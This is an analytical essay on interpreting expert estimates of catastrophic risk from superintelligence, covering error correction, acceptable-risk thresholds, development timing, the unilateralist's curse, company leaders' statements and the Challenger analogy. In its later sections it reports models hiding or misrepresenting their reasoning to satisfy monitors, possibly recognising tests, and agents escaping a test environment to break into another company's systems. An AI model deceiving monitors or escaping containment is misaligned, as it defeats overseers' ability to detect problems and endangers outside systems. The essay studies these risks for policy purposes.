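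A physicist might calculate a one-in-a-billion risk that a particle physics experiment will destroy the Earth. If the calculation has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the risk would be one in 1,000 given such a flaw, then the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the physicist's figure. Flaws of some kind are common even in good journals. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a finding that one in ten articles in Nature and the British Medical Journal had flawed statistical results.

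The three also consider that their method might be mistaken. They show that the method would matter even if there were a 90% chance that we should take safety reports at face value. In the physicist's case, the risk would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate.

Applied to AI, the formula moves both extreme estimates. If we read LeCun's "near zero" as one in 10,000, give his argument a 10% chance of being flawed, and put the risk at 5% if it is, the overall risk is about 0.5%, or fifty times higher. The same assumptions lower a 99% estimate of disaster to about 90%, and a 50% chance of a flaw lowers it to 52%. Arguments about an event with no precedent probably fail more often than one time in ten, so the larger correction seems fairer to me for both estimates.

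The formula can't supply the fallback figure, which is the risk if the argument is flawed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate this risk or the chance that the model itself is wrong. One workable choice for the fallback figure is the median estimate of other informed people. The allowance for error should depend on how well people have tested the argument. A fixed cap on confidence, such as 99%, would force us to give a 1% chance to aliens landing next year.

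Gowers takes the fourth approach, judging the reasons behind the forecasts instead of the numbers. He describes the debate as layers, with first reactions at the bottom, the standard replies above them, then replies to those replies. In January 2025, he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released, and he now thinks he offered little more than first-layer arguments. His main one was that AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone. The usual reply is that a chess program doesn't want anything in the human sense but still takes your queen. A sceptic can answer that a language model isn't built around one goal as a chess program is, to which a pessimist can reply that companies now train language models to pursue long tasks.

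This approach takes time, and a reader without technical training may not be able to tell which side has the stronger argument at the third or fourth layer. Gowers remains too uncertain to recommend a position. He also admits that he had avoided the subject, partly because he feared that believing in the danger would oblige him to act. Still, a reader who follows the layers can at least stop relying on objections that the other side answered long ago.

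Judging the reasons and allowing for error work best together, because the reasons help to decide how much weight an extreme view deserves. The table shows what happens to someone who would otherwise put the risk at 5%:

| Weight given to the extreme view | If that view is 99% | If that view is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 4.95% |
| 10% | 14.4% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 33.2% | 3.5% |

Because an estimate of 5% has much more room to rise than to fall, a small chance that the pessimists are right raises it far more than the same chance that the optimists are right lowers it. A careless choice of weight therefore causes a larger error when the weight is given to the pessimists. A reader who gives Yudkowsky and Soares a weight of 10% should be able to say which of the five steps they find convincing. Yampolskiy's main reason is that nobody could control a superintelligence even in principle, and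 he deserves additional weight only to the extent that his reasons are independent of theirs.

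## Moving from expert opinion to a judgement about safety

Suppose a reader has weighed the experts' forecasts and settled on a 5% chance that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. On that estimate, superintelligence will probably turn out well. But whether a 5% risk is low enough to accept depends on how much people stand to gain and lose.

The simplest rule compares the two. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence, B the benefit if it goes well, and L the loss if it doesn't, with both measured against never building it. The expected value of building it is:

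(1 − p)B − pL

This is above zero only when p is below B / (B + L), so the highest acceptable risk depends on how the loss compares with the gain:

| Size of the loss | Highest acceptable probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% |
| 99 times the gain | 1% |
| 999 times the gain | 0.1% |

Anyone who calls superintelligence safe because it will probably go well is assuming that a catastrophe would be no worse than success would be good. A 5% risk is acceptable to someone who thinks the loss from catastrophe would be nine times the gain from success, but not to someone who thinks it would be 99 times the gain.

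If 68% of researchers are optimists, the average estimate of the risk of catastrophe across all researchers could still be above or below a 1% limit. Suppose the optimists put the risk at 0.1%, while the other 32% expect mass unemployment but put the risk of catastrophe at only 2%. The average is then 0.7%. If the optimists instead put the risk at 5% and the pessimists put it at 30%, the average is 13%.

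The p in this rule should also be higher than many published estimates, because it is the risk if someone builds superintelligence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction and a 50% chance that superintelligence will ever be built. If no weaker AI could cause extinction, the risk from building superintelligence is 10% divided by 50%, or 20%.

### What counts as a gain or a loss

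The limit can be almost anything, depending on whose lives count and how much extra years or wealth are worth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts by counting only years of life for people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The gain is then 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so the limit is 1,360 / 1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 20 / 60, or 33%.

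The 97% limit assumes that a 1,400-year life is exactly 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and in his later models extra years are worth less. In the forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he adds that counting only existing people is one part of a plausible ethical view, not the view he would endorse overall. Another participant expected people to quote the paper in favour of speed anyway.

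Counting people who aren't born yet makes extinction a far greater loss. It also increases the gain from superintelligence, but only to the extent that it would give future people better lives than they would otherwise have had, or allow more of them to exist.

Economists have reached much lower limits on acceptable extinction risk by changing how they value wealth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to develop AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. If the planner can't reduce the risk of extinction to zero, they may prefer not to develop it, unless life can keep getting better without limit as people get richer. Otherwise, even enormous growth may not make up for the chance that everyone dies.

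Other models fall in between. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

### Building now or building later

So far the comparison has been between building superintelligence and never building it, but few people want to rule it out forever. Bostrom observes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building it eventually. When to build it is already a practical question. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have urged a slowdown, and that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models because of safety concerns.

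Let p₁ be the probability of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence now, and p₂ the probability if they build it after a delay, including any danger that the delay itself creates. Let C be the value of the benefits people lose by waiting. Waiting is better than building now when:

(p₁ − p₂)(B + L) > C

A project can therefore pass the first test and still be worth delaying. Suppose the loss is 99 times the gain and the risk is 0.5%, half the limit. Building now is better than never building. But if a year of safety work would halve the risk and reduce the gain by 3%, the lower risk is worth 25% of the gain, about eight times the reduction. If the risk is 5% and no delay would lower it, the rule favors not building at all, and waiting a year would not help.

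Bostrom makes a serious case for moving quickly. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, about 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all these deaths as soon as it arrived, and we count only existing people and value their lives equally, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A month's delay would have to lower it by more than about 0.06 points. Someone who is old or very ill may not live to benefit from a safer system that arrives later. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

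The same arithmetic can support waiting. If the median researcher's estimate of 10% is right, a one-year delay that reduced the risk to 9% would pass Bostrom's test even if only existing people mattered. Medicine will also keep improving without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer wait, because most people could then expect to live to see a safer launch. Superintelligence also wouldn't prevent every death as soon as it arrived. If it prevented only half of them, a year's delay would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.4 percentage points. Finally, humanity would survive a delay, whereas extinction would end all later opportunities.

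In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the argument for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so under Bostrom's model he has more reason than a young person to want superintelligence soon, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Much of this dispute is about how quickly safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's models, an early launch is best when progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slow, because even a long wait achieves little. The best waits are longest when progress is moderate, though they usually last less than ten years. He also expects safety research to speed up once people can study the actual system, so in many of his scenarios it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it.

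In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a delay in more detail. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, it assumes that this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. The model's figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces this kind of danger.

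A regulator in this scenario wants to keep the risk to about 1% a month but can delay development by only 12 months before a rival might take the lead. Without further safety research, the final system's risk would be 57 times the monthly limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available. The regulator can't meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

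Spending the first months entirely on safety research and then developing AI at the original speed can meet both limits. If safety research is only just productive enough for this to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. An 8% risk is much better than 75%, but it would still exceed a 1% limit on the total risk. Monthly limits can sound stricter than they are, because a 1% risk every month for 30 months adds up to about 26%.

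Gan also separates the danger of keeping a model in use from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A slowdown prolongs the danger from the current model by months, and it reduces the danger of moving to the next one only if people use the time to make that model safer.

Delays can also create new dangers. Bostrom lists many, including development moving to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, and AI could then advance explosively when the pause ends. Pausing too early could make people unwilling to support a later pause, and a temporary pause could become permanent. These possibilities belong in p₂ or C, and they could make a badly designed pause worse than none. But a list of possible side effects doesn't show how likely they are, and building immediately also has side effects.

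Bostrom's models also give a reason to make the length of the delay depend on test results. In one model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a given safety test 20% of the time. Repeated tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even with such crude tests, this approach works better than fixing a date in advance, as long as the people in charge are willing to stop when a system fails.

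### What regulators tolerate elsewhere

Regulators have long set limits on the risks that other technologies may impose. In a 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. Americans' risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit was about one in two million a year.

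Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration sets a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour for each system failure that would typically destroy an airliner. Regulators derived this limit from the historical record. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them, or one in ten million flight hours, came from failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided the one in ten million equally among them.

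Under the US Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines, the case for action on a dam is stronger when its yearly chance of failure exceeds one in 10,000, or when expected deaths exceed 0.001 a year. By the second test, a dam whose failure would kill 1,000 people should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets a general upper limit of one in 10,000 a year on a member of the public's risk of death from an industrial activity. Below that limit, operators must still reduce the risk where reasonably practicable.

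A 10% chance of human extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, gives each person about a one-in-700 chance of dying from it each year. That is 14 times the British limit and nearly 3,000 times the American nuclear limit. Over the same period, the British limit would allow a total risk of about 0.7%, and the nuclear limit about 0.004%. Most of the experts in the surveys gave estimates higher than both totals.

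The comparison shows how far "probably good" is from what regulators usually mean by safe, but it doesn't establish a risk limit for superintelligence. Engineers can support their estimates with component tests and long operating records. But if a regulator demanded proof that superintelligence had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing disaster, a developer could produce a number but not the evidence for it.

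The limits also assume that society survives the accident. Reclamation's rule becomes stricter as the death toll rises, which seems right. But if we applied it to the whole human population, it would allow an extinction risk of only about one in eight trillion a year, and nobody could show that any major technology meets that standard.

Optimists can also fairly object that a reactor mostly replaces other sources of electricity, while superintelligence might save the people it endangers. Doctors offer dying patients operations with risks that no aviation regulator would allow. But patients can refuse an operation, and most of the people superintelligence would endanger will have no such choice.

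### Optimism that depends on precautions

Some forecasters' written reasons showed that they are calm partly because they expect governments to act in time. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 2% if governments restrict dangerous AI and 10% if they don't, and considers both outcomes equally likely. The expert's overall estimate is then 6%. An official who cites the 6% as a reason to reject restrictions is mistaken, because the expert's estimate without restrictions is 10%.

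Experts think restrictions are likely. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict a new AI system's first public release for safety reasons. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. In June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them.

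The 50% forecast doesn't show how much of the experts' optimism depends on restrictions. One brief restriction on one model would make the forecast come true but might do little to prevent a catastrophe. Some forecasters expected governments to act late because companies' restraint would replace regulation. Rejecting a law wouldn't undermine optimism based on that restraint, but it would be circular to cite such optimism as a reason for companies to relax.

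The same problem affects alarming forecasts. If an expert gives a 20% chance of disaster because they expect nobody to act, that number doesn't show that disaster would still be 20% likely if governments acted.

Surveys could deal with this by asking for estimates with and without a particular precaution. The difference between the two, p₁ − p₂, is what a policymaker needs to judge whether the precaution is worth its cost. The MIT study of 272 specialists came close by asking about current trends and then about a world with cost-effective precautions.

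### How much evidence is enough

In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence we should require before accepting a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before they went ahead, that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk".

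Under a simple threshold rule, if wrongly calling a system safe would be 99 times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, we should call it safe only when we are at least 99% sure. Higher stakes raise the confidence we need before acting, but they don't make danger more probable. Anyone who also raises their estimate of p because the loss would be terrible is counting the stakes twice.

Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner's argument, saying that scientists don't need to accept or reject claims because they can report a probability and let someone else decide what to do. That would suit AI surveys, since respondents could estimate the risk at 10% and let voters and governments decide how much risk is acceptable.

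The philosopher Heather Douglas showed in 2000 why it is hard to keep the two jobs completely apart. Her examples included studies of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists disagreed about which growths on the same slides of liver tissue were cancerous. A scientist who labels every borderline growth as cancer will miss fewer real dangers but raise more false alarms. Each choice affects the risk estimate before any policymaker sees it. People who test AI face similar choices. If a model gives a false account of its own work, a tester may have to decide whether to record it as a mistake or as an attempt to deceive, and that decision changes the evidence that other experts use.

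Strict standards of evidence for safety can also conflict with standards for using government power. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think a public explanation matters most when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls much more on some people than others. Their example is restricting openly released AI models, which would deprive many people and companies of something useful because of a speculative future danger. They don't object to private decision makers using forecasts of existential risk.

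This is a good reason not to base a law on a survey average alone. But developers who build superintelligence also impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, based on a belief that it will go well, which some reasonable people reject. A government can require developers to show their evidence of safety without first deciding whether the risk is 1% or 10%. Regulators already require this of aircraft manufacturers, who must show that a new design is safe before it carries passengers.

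### Evidence from the systems themselves

AI companies have begun to publish evidence of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that there was a low risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and also covers the dangers of automated AI research and of chemical or biological weapons.

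Readers can examine this argument in a way that they can't examine a percentage in a survey. Two of its claims are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports the second claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. By Anthropic's own description, each of these shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. That works best if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason, but Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than its staff believe, which could weaken several of the arguments at once.

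METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

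If today's models are judged safe because they can't do enough harm, that is almost no evidence about the safety of superintelligence, which would by definition be far more capable. Useful evidence would have to show that training and safeguards work even when a system could cause a catastrophe. The doubt about detection also matters, because if the report would have looked much the same had the risk been higher, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should barely change anyone's estimate.

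The review has limitations too. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. The reviewers' agreement that the risk was low is still an expert opinion, but they explain their basis for it, so other people can tell when it no longer applies.

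That could happen fairly soon. Anthropic gave METR much more access to private data for a second review, which covered the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI speeds up the research that produces its successors, it could become too capable for its limits to reassure us before anyone has shown that the safeguards are good enough to rely on instead.

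## Reading expert opinion when other people decide

Evidence about safety can prevent a disaster only if someone with the power to stop a project acts on it. Most of the surveyed researchers don't have that power. A few companies and governments will decide whether anyone builds superintelligence and how carefully, and their leaders may see the risk differently from the average respondent.

Suppose a survey finds that the average researcher puts the risk at 10%. We can't tell from this average how the people who decide whether to build a system see the risk, or whether they are competing with one another. If they are more optimistic than the researchers, they may build a system that most experts would have held back. If they are less optimistic, perhaps because they have seen test results that outsiders haven't, the survey is probably out of date and its figure too low. If they are as worried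 as the researchers but are competing, they may build anyway because each expects a rival to do so.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

A group can go ahead with a harmful project even when nearly everyone in it judges the project correctly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who could each carry out a project that affects everyone. All of them care only about the common good, and each goes ahead if their own estimate of the project's value is above zero. The estimates contain random errors. If the project is in fact harmful, and each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

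1 − (1 − p)^N

If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one of them builds it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Yet a poll of the five would show a majority against building it 94% of the time.

| Developers able to act alone | If each has a 20% chance of error | If each has a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
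| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse and describe it as the reverse of Condorcet's theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to get further above the truth. When anyone can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether the action is taken. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. The landowner Thomas Austin thought a few "could do little harm" and released a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

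The chance is 67% only if the developers make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they are right or wrong together, and the chance falls back to 20%. A shared background makes a majority of researchers weaker evidence, but it also weakens the curse, so the real figure for five such developers would lie between 20% and 67%. However, developers face this decision again with every new model, which gives them more chances to make a mistake.

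Two other assumptions fit AI less well. In the model, the project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out, but many developers believe they could build AI safely where a careless rival could not. The agents in the model also have no selfish motives. But a developer who expects to earn a fortune might go ahead even after judging the project slightly harmful overall, which would make the problem worse.

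### When any one body can say no

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any one of five bodies can block a beneficial project, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 67% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. An agreement to slow AI development could have the same problem if it works only when every leading developer joins, because one developer who wrongly thinks it harmful could prevent it by refusing to join.

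Bostrom and colleagues discuss three kinds of remedy. The simplest is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Sharing may be impractical if the information is dangerous, and people often disagree afterwards, as the sceptics and pessimists did after eight weeks of discussion in Rosenberg and colleagues' experiment.

A second remedy is for each agent to correct for the curse on its own. Sensible bidders at an auction know that the winner has often overestimated the item's value, so they bid less than their own estimate. A developer should similarly ask how good the project would look if every other developer had examined it and decided not to go ahead. In one version of the model, two agents should each go ahead only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and four agents only if it is at least 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*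 argues on these lines that it is a mistake to see the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects every kind of agent. The argument is right in principle, but the remedy relies on the most optimistic developer being unusually modest.

The third remedy is for agents to defer to the group when acting, whatever they privately believe. They could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. With five developers and a 20% chance of error each, a majority vote would approve the dangerous system only about 6% of the time. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. They resumed under agreed guidelines after a conference at Asilomar the next year.

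It is hard to say who should vote. A vote among those able to build superintelligence would leave out people who never acquired the ability because they thought building it was a bad idea, and the billions of people the decision would affect. Deferring to the majority would also have stopped some valuable mavericks. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives this objection more weight, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. They reply that people may remember the mavericks' successes better than their failures. A stronger reply in this case is that societies could recover from most of history's unilateral mistakes, but not from extinction.

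### What company leaders and their staff say

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the best-known estimate by the head of a leading AI company. Asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term but saw a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He gave no date and didn't define "badly". A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute cited the same report for a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, though he mentioned neither extinction nor decades in the quoted remarks. He had earlier told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong.

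A survey would count Amodei as a net optimist, by three to one. It would also count Elon Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20% but thinks AI will most likely be good. Sundar Pichai of Google is optimistic too, but his optimism depends partly on what people like him decide to do. He calls the underlying risk "pretty high" but, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) explains, expects humanity to rally as the danger grows.

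Some senior staff are at least as worried. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. According to International Business Times, he considers present chatbots a low extinction risk but worries about AI that improves itself. In the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

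Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted Hubinger's statement, accused his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, of acting irresponsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first".

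In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that a model isn't safe merely because nobody outside the company can use it, and that it might delay or withhold models even at a competitive cost.

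Insiders disagree about whether the people in charge are more or less worried than everyone else. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon said that executives who sound measured in public express fear in private. But employees at several companies told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Both accounts could be accurate if they describe different companies, or if senior researchers worry more than the executives who answer to investors. The company leaders who give numbers seem at least as worried as the median surveyed researcher. Their statements fit the case of worried competitors better than the case of decision-makers who see little danger.

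### Why worried people keep building

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's strategy is to show that a careful company can succeed, so that others copy its safety practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, argues that developers and governments can change the risk of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds.

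This reasoning can lead a developer to build a system that it considers very dangerous. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it builds the system and 23% if it leaves the work to its rivals. It will build, although it would much prefer an agreed slowdown that cut the risk to 8%. If five developers reason this way, all five will build, and none can cut the risk to 8% alone.

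Some of the five may also be wrong about the 23%. Each believes that its own involvement makes the world safer, but another strong competitor can make everyone else hurry. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead helps Anthropic influence others but "also accelerates the field". If a developer's involvement actually raised the risk from 17% to 20%, the developer would have good financial reasons not to notice.

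AI companies are under pressure to compete. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki according to Willison, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Their statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) gives an example from earlier that year. The Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after a dispute in which the company refused to yield on safety grounds, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

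Companies do sometimes slow down alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks. But OpenAI released the model about two weeks later, and Nolan reports that by 28 August it had already begun training a significantly more powerful one. This suggests that companies can delay briefly despite competition, but it is little evidence that one would accept a long delay.

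### How much weight insiders deserve

Insiders know things that the surveyed researchers could not have known. The latest AI Impacts round dates from December 2024, so it doesn't cover models that companies trained in 2026. What the staff told Mills is therefore mostly new evidence, especially about how the models behave in tests. It is weaker evidence about the chance of extinction, because a researcher who has seen a model hide its reasoning does not learn from that whether a much stronger model would kill anyone.

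Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some commentators saw Hubinger's statement as a blunder, and others as "fear marketing" shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. We can estimate how much such a motive would matter. Suppose there is a 60% chance that senior staff would sound the alarm if the danger were serious and a 20% chance if it were not. Their alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the benefit to sales raises that 20% to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.5.

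The marketing theory explains some statements much better than others. A company might gain from telling customers that its product is extremely powerful, but it is harder to see how it gains when its head of alignment research says the company has no plan for controlling the next stage. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* notes that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale. We can infer little from that, because companies have to disclose risks to investors.

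A chief executive's call for a slowdown deserves more suspicion, because a slowdown could help whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Karpf seems right to separate these questions. Amodei's motives affect how much we should trust his estimate of the risk, but even a sincere executive might be the wrong person to set the limits.

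Mills's account relies on unnamed sources, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Its "many" could mean 10% of the staff or 60%. The account shows that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but we can't tell from it what the average employee thinks.

### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. If the managers' estimate had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

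The engineers' figure was much closer to the record. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed (about 1 in 24). Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate for mature rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the old rockets had carried no crew, and that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The shuttle programme eventually lost 2 of its 135 flights (about 1 in 68).

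Before the accident, managers could point to 24 flights without a loss. But if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights, and if it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. The 24 flights therefore favoured the managers' lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

Those flights had also produced warnings. Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case by a third of the seal's radius. Tests had shown that a seal failed only when the damage was three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a new bridge's beam under its normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

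AI companies could make the same mistake. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, but Amodei argues that the incident is not reassuring, because more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

The technical staff disagreed too, which complicates the case's frequent use as a simple lesson about trusting engineers. Engineers at the manufacturer estimated the risk of a main engine failure on the shuttle at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. AI researchers have nothing like the record of 2,900 earlier launches, and the leaders of AI companies are not publicly a thousand times more optimistic than their staff. The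 case is still relevant because the average belief at NASA had no effect on the launch. The mean of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 200, but the people in charge acted as though the risk was far lower.

### Questions that would help a decider

Most surveys ask for one probability that covers every possible developer and policy, which hides how much the decisions matter. Consider two experts who both put the risk at 10%:

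| Scenario | Its probability | First expert's risk | Second expert's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developers, enforced rules, slow progress | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| A race with few rules | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| Overall | | 10% | 10% |

If a new law raised the probability of the careful scenario to 80%, the first expert's estimate would stay at 10%, while the second's would fall to 5.2%. A government that sees only the overall figure can't tell which of the two experts gave it.

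A more useful question would specify the developer, the rules and the pace of AI progress. For example, researchers could estimate the chance of an extinction-level outcome within ten years if a particular company is the first to automate its own research, outside evaluators must approve each new model, and capabilities advance no faster than they did in 2025. They could then repeat the estimate with one of these conditions changed. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect preliminary forecasts like these from AI models, under several policy scenarios.

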